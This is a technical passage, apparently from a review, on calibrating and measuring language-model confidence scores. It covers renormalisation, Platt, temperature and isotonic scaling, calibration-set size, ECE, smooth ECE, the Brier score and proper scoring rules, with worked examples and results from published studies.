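Müller and colleagues offer a likely reason. They measured how much probability models placed on the letters A to D in multiple-choice tests. With one prompt, the four letters received an average total of 0.24 from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and 0.99 from instruction-tuned models. With another prompt, the totals were 0.59 for base models and 0.36 for instruction-tuned models. The raw probability of one letter can't exceed the total for all four, so a base model could answer 80% of the questions correctly and still have an average raw confidence below 0.24. The team concluded that probability outside the letters mainly reflected how well the model had understood the format of the task, rather than general uncertainty, as they had thought it might. They also concluded that raw probabilities gave a misleading picture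 of calibration. Renormalising markedly improved the calibration of one 24-billion-parameter base model from Mistral.

The effect on calibration can be large even for instruction-tuned models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five of them on five datasets with five versions of the prompt. Renormalising changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average, and by 0.247 when the prompt included three worked examples. In the most extreme case, where the prompt asked for a different format, the ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066. But Xie and colleagues state that the ECE stayed about the same in their tests, so the size of the effect depends on the model and prompt.

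Renormalised values can still be far from calibrated. Gemma-3-4B answered 63.1% of the questions correctly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a text, and its renormalised confidence had an ECE of 0.357. This is only slightly better than the ECE of 0.369 it would have had with a confidence of 1 in every answer. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it is right. Renormalising can't fix this, because almost no probability lies outside the letters. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also renormalises over the option letters, and reports that the confidence models stated in words or numbers was often slightly better calibrated than the renormalised values.

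Software can also introduce errors, because it often returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Xie and colleagues count any missing option as 0, so if "Yes" has a probability of 0.002 and "No" is missing, the renormalised confidence is 1, even though the model was very unlikely to say either. Müller and colleagues had to leave one base model out of this experiment because none of the four letters reached its top 20. When a label consists of several tokens, *UniJev* (2026) uses the probability of the whole label, since labels such as "AA" and "AB" may share their first token.

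### Why the scores cannot supply the accuracy

All these methods, except the version of UNCERTAINTY-LINE that uses marked answers, give the same results whether the answers are right or wrong. In the worked example, the new answer would get 0.91 from linear scaling and 0.60 from quantile scaling if all ten calibration answers were right, and the same values if all ten were wrong.

For example, suppose a model is right on 95% of trivia questions and 20% of hard physics problems, and someone fits a separate quantile map to each task. Average confidence will be about 0.5 on both tasks, so the ECE must be at least about 0.45 on the trivia questions and 0.30 on the physics problems. A physics answer with a confidence of 0.9 is less uncertain than 90% of the model's other physics answers, but it may still be more likely to be wrong than right.

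Fitting one map to all the tasks together avoids forcing the same average on each. If the map always decreases as uncertainty rises, it also keeps the order of answers from different tasks, apart from ties. Separate maps can reverse that order. Suppose the ten scores above come from trivia questions, and ten translations have scores of 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25 and 30. A new trivia answer scores 4.5 and a new translation scores 7.

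| | Trivia answer | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw uncertainty | 4.5 | 7 |
| One quantile map for both tasks | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Separate quantile maps | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Which order is better depends on why the translations have higher scores. Separate maps remove a distortion if the translations are simply longer, but hide a real difference if they are worse. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires data on outcomes.

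Vashurin and colleagues found that linear and quantile scaling barely changed the ranking of answers in their benchmark, shifting PRR by at most 0.002 for any of 23 scores. They also fitted each kind of map to all the datasets together and measured the average squared difference between confidence and answer quality, as graded by AlignScore. For almost every score, this error was larger for linear and quantile scaling than for maps fitted to outcomes.

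## Fitting a map from scores to observed accuracy

A calibration map uses outcomes as well as scores, so it can reflect how often a model is right. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, describes calibration as fitting a regression from a classifier's output to a probability. For language models, the input is an uncertainty score and the target is whether each answer is correct.

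Take the ten calibration answers from the last section, and suppose that a marker has judged each one right (1) or wrong (0):

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the ten answers are right. The new answer still scores 1.0. Linear scaling gave it a confidence of 0.91 and quantile scaling gave it 0.60.

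### Platt scaling

Platt scaling assumes that accuracy follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, as uncertainty rises:

$$c(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{au + b}}$$

The only parameters are the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$. One chooses the values that make the observed outcomes most probable, by maximising the product of $c(u_i)$ over the right answers and $1 - c(u_i)$ over the wrong ones. For the ten answers this gives $a = 0.53$ and $b = -1.51$, and the new answer gets a confidence of 0.73. If the score is a probability, such as P(True), one usually converts it to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, before fitting.

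The intercept moves the whole curve up or down to match the base rate. At the best-fitting values, the average confidence on the calibration set equals the share of correct answers, which is 0.6 here. Methods that use scores alone cannot guarantee this.

Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so it doesn't require much data. CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo*, part of the documentation for a library of uncertainty scores, recommends it for small datasets and isotonic regression for larger ones.

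The drawback of Platt scaling is that its curve has a fixed shape. John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose calibration curves tend to be S-shaped, according to scikit-learn. There is no general reason why accuracy should follow the same shape as semantic entropy rises. The logistic curve also approaches 0 as uncertainty grows, so the calibration answer with a score of 9.0 gets a confidence of only 0.04. On an exam with four options, random guesses are right about a quarter of the time, so Platt scaling may give the most uncertain answers too little confidence.

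### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, $T$. It works on logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each token or option before turning them into probabilities. Dividing every logit $z_i$ by $T$ gives new probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Suppose a model assigns 0.98 to one of two options and 0.02 to the other. With $T = 2$, the probabilities become 0.875 and 0.125. One usually picks the temperature that makes the correct options in the calibration set most probable. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the options within a question rank by probability, so the model's answer stays the same.

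Temperature scaling doesn't apply to the ten scores in the example, or to a confidence that a model states in words, because neither comes with logits.

With two options, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling on the log-odds with a slope of $1/T$ and no intercept. Without an intercept, the average confidence need not match the base rate. However high the temperature, the confidence in the preferred option can't fall below 0.5 with two options, or below 0.25 with four. If the model's accuracy on some kind of question is below this minimum, no temperature will remove its overconfidence on those questions.

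### Histogram binning

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. It divides the calibration set into groups with similar scores and uses the average outcome in each group as the confidence:

$$c(u) = \frac{1}{|B(u)|} \sum_{i \in B(u)} y_i$$

Here $B(u)$ is the bin that contains the score $u$, and $y_i$ is the outcome of answer $i$. Each bin has one fitted value. LM-Polygraph sets the bin edges so that every bin holds about the same number of answers.

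Suppose the answers are split into two bins of five. Four of the five answers with the lowest scores are correct, as are two of the other five. The new answer falls in the first bin, so it gets a confidence of 0.80. If the edge between the bins lies halfway between the two groups, at 1.35, an answer scoring 1.34 also gets 0.80, while one scoring 1.36 gets 0.40.

More bins would make the jumps smaller if there were enough data, but here they mostly add noise. Five bins of two answers each have accuracies of 1, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5. The new answer lies between the second and third bins, so it would get either 0.5 or 1 depending on where the edge between them is placed. The third bin also gets a higher confidence than the second, even though its answers are more uncertain.

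### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression avoids such reversals and doesn't need bin edges. With the answers in order of rising uncertainty, it finds the confidence values that are closest to the outcomes and never increase:

$$\min_{c_1 \ge c_2 \ge \dots \ge c_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The standard way to solve this is the pool adjacent violators algorithm, which starts with the outcomes. Wherever a value is lower than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If the new average is still out of order with a neighbour, it adds the neighbour to the block and averages again. It stops when no violations are left.

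| Step | Values, from least to most uncertain |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Pool the 4th and 5th | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Add the 6th to that block | 1, 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Pool the 8th and 9th | 1, 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Add the 7th to that block | 1, 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 |

The new answer's score lies between the fourth and fifth scores, which share a block, so it gets 0.67. Each block is in effect a bin, but the data determine how many blocks there are and where each one starts and ends. The number of blocks usually grows with the size of the calibration set. The scores affect the fit only through their order.

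This flexibility makes isotonic regression prone to overfitting, particularly at the ends of the score range. In the example, every answer with a score of up to 0.5 gets a confidence of exactly 1, based on three correct answers. A model that was right on 37% of such answers would get three in a row right about 5% of the time.

Isotonic regression is also harder to use when every option in a multiple-choice question needs a confidence value. In *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, Arad and Rosset (2025) note that fitting a separate isotonic map to each class has worked less well than fitting parametric curves. One difficulty is that separate maps can produce values that don't add up to 1. If they give four options 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing by the total of 1.2 lowers the first to 0.5, even if options given 0.6 were correct 60% of the time.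 Arad and Rosset therefore propose methods that account for this normalisation.

### Centred isotonic regression

Plain isotonic regression gives 0.67 to every answer with a score from 0.9 to 1.6, although accuracy probably falls gradually over that range. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) modifies the method for medical studies that estimate how the response to a drug changes with the dose. The modified version replaces each block with one point at the block's average score and joins the points with straight lines. Blocks with a value of exactly 0 or 1 stay flat, because those are the limits of the scale.

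In the example, the block with a value of 0.67 moves to $(0.9 + 1.1 + 1.6)/3 = 1.2$, and the block with a value of 0.33 moves to 2.93. The new answer now lies on the line between the last of the three 1s, at a score of 0.5, and the point at 1.2:

$$c(1.0) = 1 - \frac{1.0 - 0.5}{1.2 - 0.5} \times (1 - 0.67) = 0.76$$

The argument for centring is that when two values are in the wrong order, one is probably too low and the other too high. Averaging them cancels much of the error, but the result is an estimate for the middle of the block, not its ends. In Oron and Flournoy's simulations, centring substantially reduced the error with small to moderate samples. Oron (2023) also recommends it, particularly for small samples, in *cir*, a software package for the method. The benefit could differ for language models, because dose studies usually test several patients at each of a few doses, while most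 uncertainty scores occur only once in a calibration set.

Centring also makes it easier to choose a cut-off. If a system should accept only answers with an expected accuracy of at least 0.8, the cut-off is a score of 0.92, where the centred map reaches 0.8. The map has no flat stretches between 0 and 1 in this example, so each confidence value in that range corresponds to exactly one score.

If the first or last block has a value other than 0 or 1, Oron and Flournoy's published algorithm keeps the map flat from the block's centre to the edge of the score range. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.cir_model* departs from this by placing the block's value at the edge itself. This avoids ties, but it also moves the map away from the observed average. Suppose the scores in the first block are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with an average outcome of 0.9, and the next point is 0.6 at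 a score of 2. The code draws a line from 0.9 at a score of 0 to 0.6 at a score of 2, which gives the first block an average confidence of only 0.825. Graded outcomes rarely average exactly 0 or 1, so this will affect most maps for translations and summaries.

### How much a single answer can change the map

The table shows the new answer's confidence under each map, before and after each of three changes. In the second column of results, the outlier of 9.0 becomes 5.0. In the third, the software replaces the scores, which are negative log-likelihoods, with one minus the answer's probability. In the last, the marker accepts the answer that scored 0.9.

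| Map | Original | Outlier becomes 5.0 | One minus probability | One more answer marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Two bins | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Isotonic | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Centred isotonic | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Changing the scores has little effect on the confidence these maps give. Linear scaling gave values from 0.45 to 0.91 under the same changes, so fitting to outcomes largely removes the dependence on units. The maps are much more sensitive to the outcomes, and changing a single mark raises the new answer's confidence by 14 points with Platt scaling, 20 with two bins and 33 with isotonic regression.

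For the same reason, the error on the calibration set is a poor guide to the error on new answers. In the example, the isotonic map has an average squared error of 0.133 on the ten answers used to fit it. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.isotonic_pcc* contains a fairer check called leave-one-out, which fits the map to all the answers except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every answer. Under this check, plain isotonic regression has an error of 0.334, which is worse than the 0.296 from ignoring the scores and predicting the share of correct answers among the other nine. Ten answers are therefore too few for isotonic regression to be useful here, even though the scores do contain some information.

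### The LM-Polygraph normalisation experiment

Vashurin and colleagues tested two such maps in their benchmark under the name "performance-calibrated confidence", one using histogram binning and the other using centred isotonic regression.

The experiment used seven datasets:

| Dataset | Task |
|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a text |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions |
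| GSM8K | School mathematics problems |
| XSum | Summaries of news articles |
| WMT'14 | Translation from French to English |
| WMT'19 | Translation from German to English |

The researchers set aside 1,000 training examples from each dataset to fit the maps. On separate test examples, both forms of map had a clearly lower average squared error than linear and quantile scaling for almost every uncertainty score.

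The isotonic form's better result is unsurprising. Linear and quantile scaling both produce confidence values that never increase with uncertainty. On the calibration set, plain isotonic regression finds the map with the lowest squared error among all maps with that property, and the centred form is a small modification of it. On the ten answers above, the squared error is 0.220 for linear scaling, 0.205 for quantile scaling and 0.133 for plain isotonic regression. The isotonic map can do worse on new answers if it overfits or if the new answers are of a different kind, but neither was likely here, with thousands of calibration answers and with test answers from the same datasets. The experiment confirms that fitting the map to outcomes helps, which is useful to anyone planning to use linear scaling, but it is a weak test of whether the resulting values are well calibrated.

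Vashurin and colleagues also checked whether the maps changed the ranking of answers, as measured by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). With the isotonic form, PRR changed by no more than 0.001 for 22 of the 23 scores. It fell by 0.031 for the other score, which is based on word overlap between sampled answers.

Binning had much larger effects in both directions. It raised the PRR of P(True) by 0.784, probably because raw P(True) ranked many answers the wrong way round. A binned map can correct this by giving high confidence to a bin with high uncertainty if its answers turn out to be good, whereas an isotonic map can at most give that bin the same confidence as bins with lower uncertainty. Binning lowered the PRR of the score that counts distinct meanings among sampled answers by 0.375, perhaps because this score takes only a few whole-number values, which may make it hard to form bins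 of equal size. Vashurin and colleagues recommend the isotonic form because it improves calibration without disturbing the ranking, but this leaves open whether a map should always keep the order of answers.

The main limitation is that Vashurin and colleagues fitted each map to all the datasets combined and averaged the error over the combined test sets. Suppose answers with a certain score have an average quality of 0.95 on trivia questions and 0.55 on translations, and both are equally common. The best single map gives them all a confidence of 0.75, which matches the average across both tasks but is off by 0.2 on each. The results therefore don't show that a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to the same average quality on TriviaQA as on WMT'19, or that it is accurate on either.

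Users of LM-Polygraph may get a different kind of map from the one in the experiment. Its documentation lists isotonic scaling as the default method, but with a separate calibration set for each dataset.

### How many labelled answers a map needs

In a histogram bin with $n$ answers and a true accuracy of $p$, the observed accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a true accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is 0.18 with five answers, 0.057 with 50 and 0.04 with 100. For the observed accuracy to fall within five percentage points of the true accuracy 95% of the time, each bin needs about 250 answers, or 2,500 for ten bins. Graded outcomes can require far fewer, because they often vary less. If the quality of the answers in a bin has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 60 are enough.

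LM-Polygraph's documentation gives 1,000 answers as the default size of a calibration set, and its *Core Normalization Configuration* uses ten bins in its example settings. With 100 answers per bin, a true accuracy of 0.8 could easily produce a fitted confidence anywhere between 0.72 and 0.88.

Experiments with language models suggest that much smaller calibration sets can help. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, GSMHard (a version of GSM8K with harder numbers) and SVAMP (simpler word problems). The full calibration sets contained 7,473, 919 and 700 answers respectively. One of the scores was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, excluding the reasoning before it. The table shows this score's expected calibration error (ECE)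 for two of the models, before and after fitting a map on the same dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
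| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 94.3% | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.035 |

Both maps reduced the error for this score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and isotonic regression reduced it more than temperature scaling in every one. Temperature scaling's lack of an intercept may be part of the reason. For P(True), Ma and colleagues used Platt scaling with both parameters, which gave a lower ECE than isotonic regression in eight combinations, a higher ECE in six and the same ECE in one.

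The fitted Platt curves also map the same score to very different confidences on different tasks. Assuming that the slope and intercept apply to the log-odds, a P(True) of 0.9 from Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to a confidence of 0.84 on GSM8K but only 0.38 on GSMHard. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, the fitted slope had the wrong sign, so a higher P(True) led to a lower confidence. The model got only about 6% of these problems wrong, so the 700 calibration answers used to estimate the slope probably included about 40 errors.

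Ma and colleagues tested how much data was necessary by fitting maps for Llama-3.1-8B to random calibration sets of different sizes. The calibration error fell quickly as the sets grew, and 50 answers were often enough for a substantial improvement. This is consistent with the figure of 250 answers per bin because the raw scores were so overconfident. On GSMHard, the average confidence was about 0.97 and the accuracy 0.35. Fifty answers are enough to estimate the overall accuracy with a standard error of about seven points, and correcting the overall level removes most of the 62-point error. Checking whether confidence values of 0.6 and 0.7 each match the observed accuracy takes more answers.

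Much of the improvement in ECE seems to come from learning the base rate. To check this, one can compare the Brier score after calibration with $p(1-p)$, the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy $p$. The constant has a slight advantage because it uses the accuracy on the test set.

| Model | Dataset | Brier before | Brier, temperature | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
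| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.606 | 0.219 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the calibrated values were slightly better than the constant. For Qwen3-4B, they were no better, and isotonic regression was slightly worse on GSMHard, at 0.217. This model's raw confidence was close to 1 on almost every answer, right or wrong, so the maps had little information for telling the two apart. Improving the score can help more than improving the map. Averaging the token probabilities over the whole solution, including the reasoning, gave Llama-3.1-8B a Brier score of 0.131 on GSM8K without any calibration. Its ECE was 0.053 before isotonic regression and 0.054 after.

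The number of wrong answers in the calibration set also matters. Ma and colleagues found that GSMHard required fewer calibration answers than the two easier datasets, which they attribute to the larger number of confident mistakes in a random sample. Fifty answers from Llama-3.1-8B would include about 33 wrong ones on GSMHard, but about nine on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model in the study, answered 97.2% of the SVAMP problems correctly. A random sample of 50 of its answers would have about a 24% chance of containing no mistakes, and an isotonic map fitted to such a mistake-free sample would give every answer a confidence of 1.

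Ma and colleagues suggest that sampling wrong answers more often could make calibration more efficient. The fit would then have to reduce each wrong answer's weight in proportion to how much it was oversampled. Otherwise, a calibration set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would produce an average confidence of about 0.5, even for a model that is right 97% of the time.

A larger calibration set helps only if its answers resemble those the map will be applied to. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE of P(True) from 0.055 to 0.076, even with 7,473 calibration answers, which should be enough to keep random errors in the map small. The calibration answers came from the dataset's public training questions and the test answers from its test questions. If the model had seen the training questions during its own training, it could have been more accurate on them,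 and the map would then have overestimated its accuracy on the test questions.

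## Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a reliability diagram, which groups answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's share of correct answers against its average confidence. Calibrated values lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Weather forecasters were compiling tables of this kind by 1920, as Błasiok and Nakkiran mention in *Smooth ECE* (2024).

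Let bin $b$ hold $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and average outcome $\bar{y}_b$. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b| \qquad\qquad \text{MCE} = \max_b |\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b|$$

Take a system that uses only four confidence values, each for 25 answers:

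| Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 18 of 25 | 0.72 | +0.22 |
| 0.86 | 21 of 25 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| 0.78 | 15 of 25 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| 0.62 | 20 of 25 | 0.80 | −0.18 |

With one bin for each value, the ECE is 0.15 and the MCE is 0.22.

### How the bins change the result

Most systems produce too many different values for this, so the researcher has to choose the bins. Bins of equal width give very different results for the same 100 answers:

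| Number of bins | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With five bins, the answers at 0.62 and 0.78 fall into the same bin. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so underconfidence at one value cancels equal overconfidence at the other. Errors on different tasks can cancel in the same way. The ECE falls here because going from three bins to five moves the bin edges. Splitting the existing bins could never lower it.

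*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) also describes equal-size bins, which each hold the same number of answers. These suit language models better than equal-width bins when confidence is nearly always high. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on GSMHard was about 0.97, so at least 70% of its answers must have had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Ten equal-width bins would put all of those answers in the top bin.

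Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, tested how the number of bins affects the measured calibration error of an image classifier. They applied Platt scaling to a model that was right on 64.3% of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and checked it on 25,000 separate images. They measured error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which is the square root of the average squared gap. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. ECE behaved similarly.

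Kumar and colleagues also proved that, sampling noise aside, binning can only understate the calibration error. For any set of bins, the binned error can be 0 when the true error is at least 0.49. So no fixed set of bins can measure the calibration error of a map with a continuous range of outputs, such as Platt scaling, unless one assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

Their remedy is to fit a curve, divide its outputs into bins, and replace each output with the average output in its bin. The system then uses only a limited number of values, so one can check the accuracy at each. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, this method gave a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning, with 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins per class. Histogram binning averages outcomes of 0 and 1, which vary much more within a bin than the outputs of a fitted curve.

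### Debiased and smoothed measures

Finer bins reveal more of the true error, but they also hold fewer answers, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy then inflate the result. A debiased estimator subtracts the expected inflation from the squared gaps:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

For the 100 answers above, with one bin per value, this correction lowers the mean squared gap from 0.028 to 0.021 and the root-mean-square gap from 0.17 to 0.14. Kumar and colleagues took the estimator from weather forecasting and proved that it needs far fewer answers than the uncorrected estimate. For a given relative precision, the number of answers needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself. For ECE, which doesn't square the gaps, they offer a correction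 that works well in experiments but has no such proof.

ECE is also sensitive to tiny changes in confidence, which debiasing doesn't fix. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If the confidence of every right answer falls to 0.499 and that of every wrong answer rises to 0.501, the ECE, with one bin per value, jumps to 0.501, because all the answers at 0.499 are right and all those at 0.501 are wrong. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, worked out exactly where such jumps occur and proposed a continuous alternative.

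Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a sliding average. At each point $t$ between 0 and 1, they average the differences between outcome $Y$ and confidence $C$, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to $t$. They then add up the absolute values over all $t$:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,E\big[K_\sigma(t, C)\,(Y - C)\big]\right| dt$$

The weight $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. A wider curve never raises the result, so exactly one width satisfies $\text{smECE}_\sigma = \sigma$. This width is the smooth ECE, so the user doesn't have to choose one. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth ECE is about 0.02.

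The smooth ECE is tied to the distance to calibration, $d$. This is the smallest average change to the confidence values that would make them perfectly calibrated, about 0.001 in the example. Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d \;\le\; \text{smECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}$$

They add that ordinary bins are reasonable when a system uses only a few values and the bins line up with them. This applies to language models that choose from a fixed list of phrases or state their confidence in multiples of 10%. Anyone comparing published figures should also check which definition was used, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure also called smooth ECE, and a "smooth calibration error" that differs from both.

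Small distances can still matter to people who act on the values. Someone who accepts answers with a confidence above 0.5 would, in the example, accept every wrong answer and reject every right one. ECE gives a warning here and smooth ECE barely does. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) cites a result that makes this precise. Let $L$ be the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by taking the confidence values at face value. Then

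$$\text{ECE}^2 \le L \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

A low ECE therefore protects every such decision, provided it is the true ECE and not a binned estimate that hides errors. The paper proposes a measure and proves that it gives this kind of protection, is continuous, agrees broadly with the distance to calibration, and can be estimated from a sample.

Other work tries to estimate the true calibration error without bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes an estimate that has no settings to tune and can't be much higher than the true root-mean-square calibration error. It also won't be much lower if accuracy doesn't rise and fall too much as confidence changes. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since no finite sample can rule out rapid swings in accuracy between the observed confidence values.

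### Why a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration

The Brier score needs no bins, so it may look like a simpler measure of calibration. But it measures something else as well. Let $a(C) = E[Y \mid C]$ be the accuracy among answers with confidence $C$. The difference between confidence and outcome has two parts:

$$C - Y = \big(C - a(C)\big) + \big(a(C) - Y\big)$$

Squaring and averaging gives the squares of both parts and a cross term. The cross term is 0, because outcomes at any given confidence average $a(C)$. This leaves

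$$\underbrace{E[(C-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{E[(C-a(C))^2]}_{\text{squared calibration error}} + \underbrace{E[(a(C)-Y)^2]}_{\text{remaining variance}}$$

For right-or-wrong outcomes, the remaining variance is the average of $a(C)(1-a(C))$, where $a(C)$ is the accuracy of answers with confidence $C$. It is 0 only if the answers at each confidence value are all right or all wrong. The variance is smaller when a system better separates right answers from wrong ones.

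The table compares three systems that each answer 74% of questions correctly. One is the example with four values, and another gives every answer a confidence of 0.74. The third, the "separating" system, gives half its answers a confidence of 0.88 and the other half 0.60. It gets 98% of the higher-confidence answers right and 50% of the others.

| System | ECE | Squared calibration error | Remaining variance | Brier score |
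|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four values | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.184 | 0.212 |
| Constant 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Separating | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.135 | 0.145 |

The separating system has the best Brier score, although its confidence is off by ten points on every answer. The constant is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which answers to check. It still has a better Brier score than the system with four values, which separates right answers from wrong ones too weakly to make up for its calibration error.

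In LM-Polygraph's normalisation experiment, Vashurin and colleagues measured calibration by mean squared error. If a map gives every score a different confidence, it doesn't change which answers share a confidence value. The variance in correctness among answers with the same confidence therefore stays the same, and any change in squared error comes from calibration. Linear scaling and centred isotonic regression nearly meet this condition, so comparing them on the same uncertainty score is fair. Comparing the squared errors of two different uncertainty scores would mix calibration with discrimination.

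Ou and colleagues also list the Brier score as a calibration measure, alongside ECE and MCE. Their results for Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA show how the measures can disagree. Sequence probability had a slightly worse ECE than the eigenvalue score (52.4 compared with 50.3, in percent) but a much better Brier score (36.9 compared with 44.0). A likely reason is that squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Being off by 0.5 on every answer gives the same ECE as being off by 1 on half of them and by 0 on the rest, but the squared calibration error is 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Discrimination doesn't explain the disagreement, since the AUROCs were 67.6 for sequence probability and 69.9 for the eigenvalue score.

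One solution is to report calibration and the remaining variance separately. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) puts both on one diagram. In its experiments, it was hard to choose between histogram binning and isotonic regression from smooth calibration plots alone, because the plots didn't show how much information each method had kept.

### Scores that reward false confidence

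Despite mixing two quantities, the Brier score never rewards a system for misstating its confidence. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the system states $x$, the expected score is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $x = p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other value gives a worse one.

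Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, used a rule that isn't proper. They put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four language models and asked each model how confident it was in its answer, from 1 to 100. A correct answer with confidence $x$ earned $x$ points and a wrong one lost $x$ points. The expected score is

$$px - (1-p)x = x(2p-1)$$

The expected score is linear in $x$, so the best choice is always at one end of the scale, 100 if $p$ is above one half and 1 if $p$ is below. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating the accurate value of 60 gives 12 points on average, while stating 100 gives 20.

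Saadat and Nemzer take a positive total as a sign of good calibration and a negative one as a sign of systematic overconfidence on wrong answers. To test this, the last two columns show what each model would have scored if it had always stated a confidence of 100, and if it had always stated its own accuracy, which would make it perfectly calibrated.

| Model | Correct | Reported score | Always 100 | Always its accuracy |
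|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 13,795 | 13,800 | 11,661 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 8,543 | 6,600 | 4,389 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7,876 | 6,200 | 4,061 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | −1,785 | −5,400 | −1,971 |

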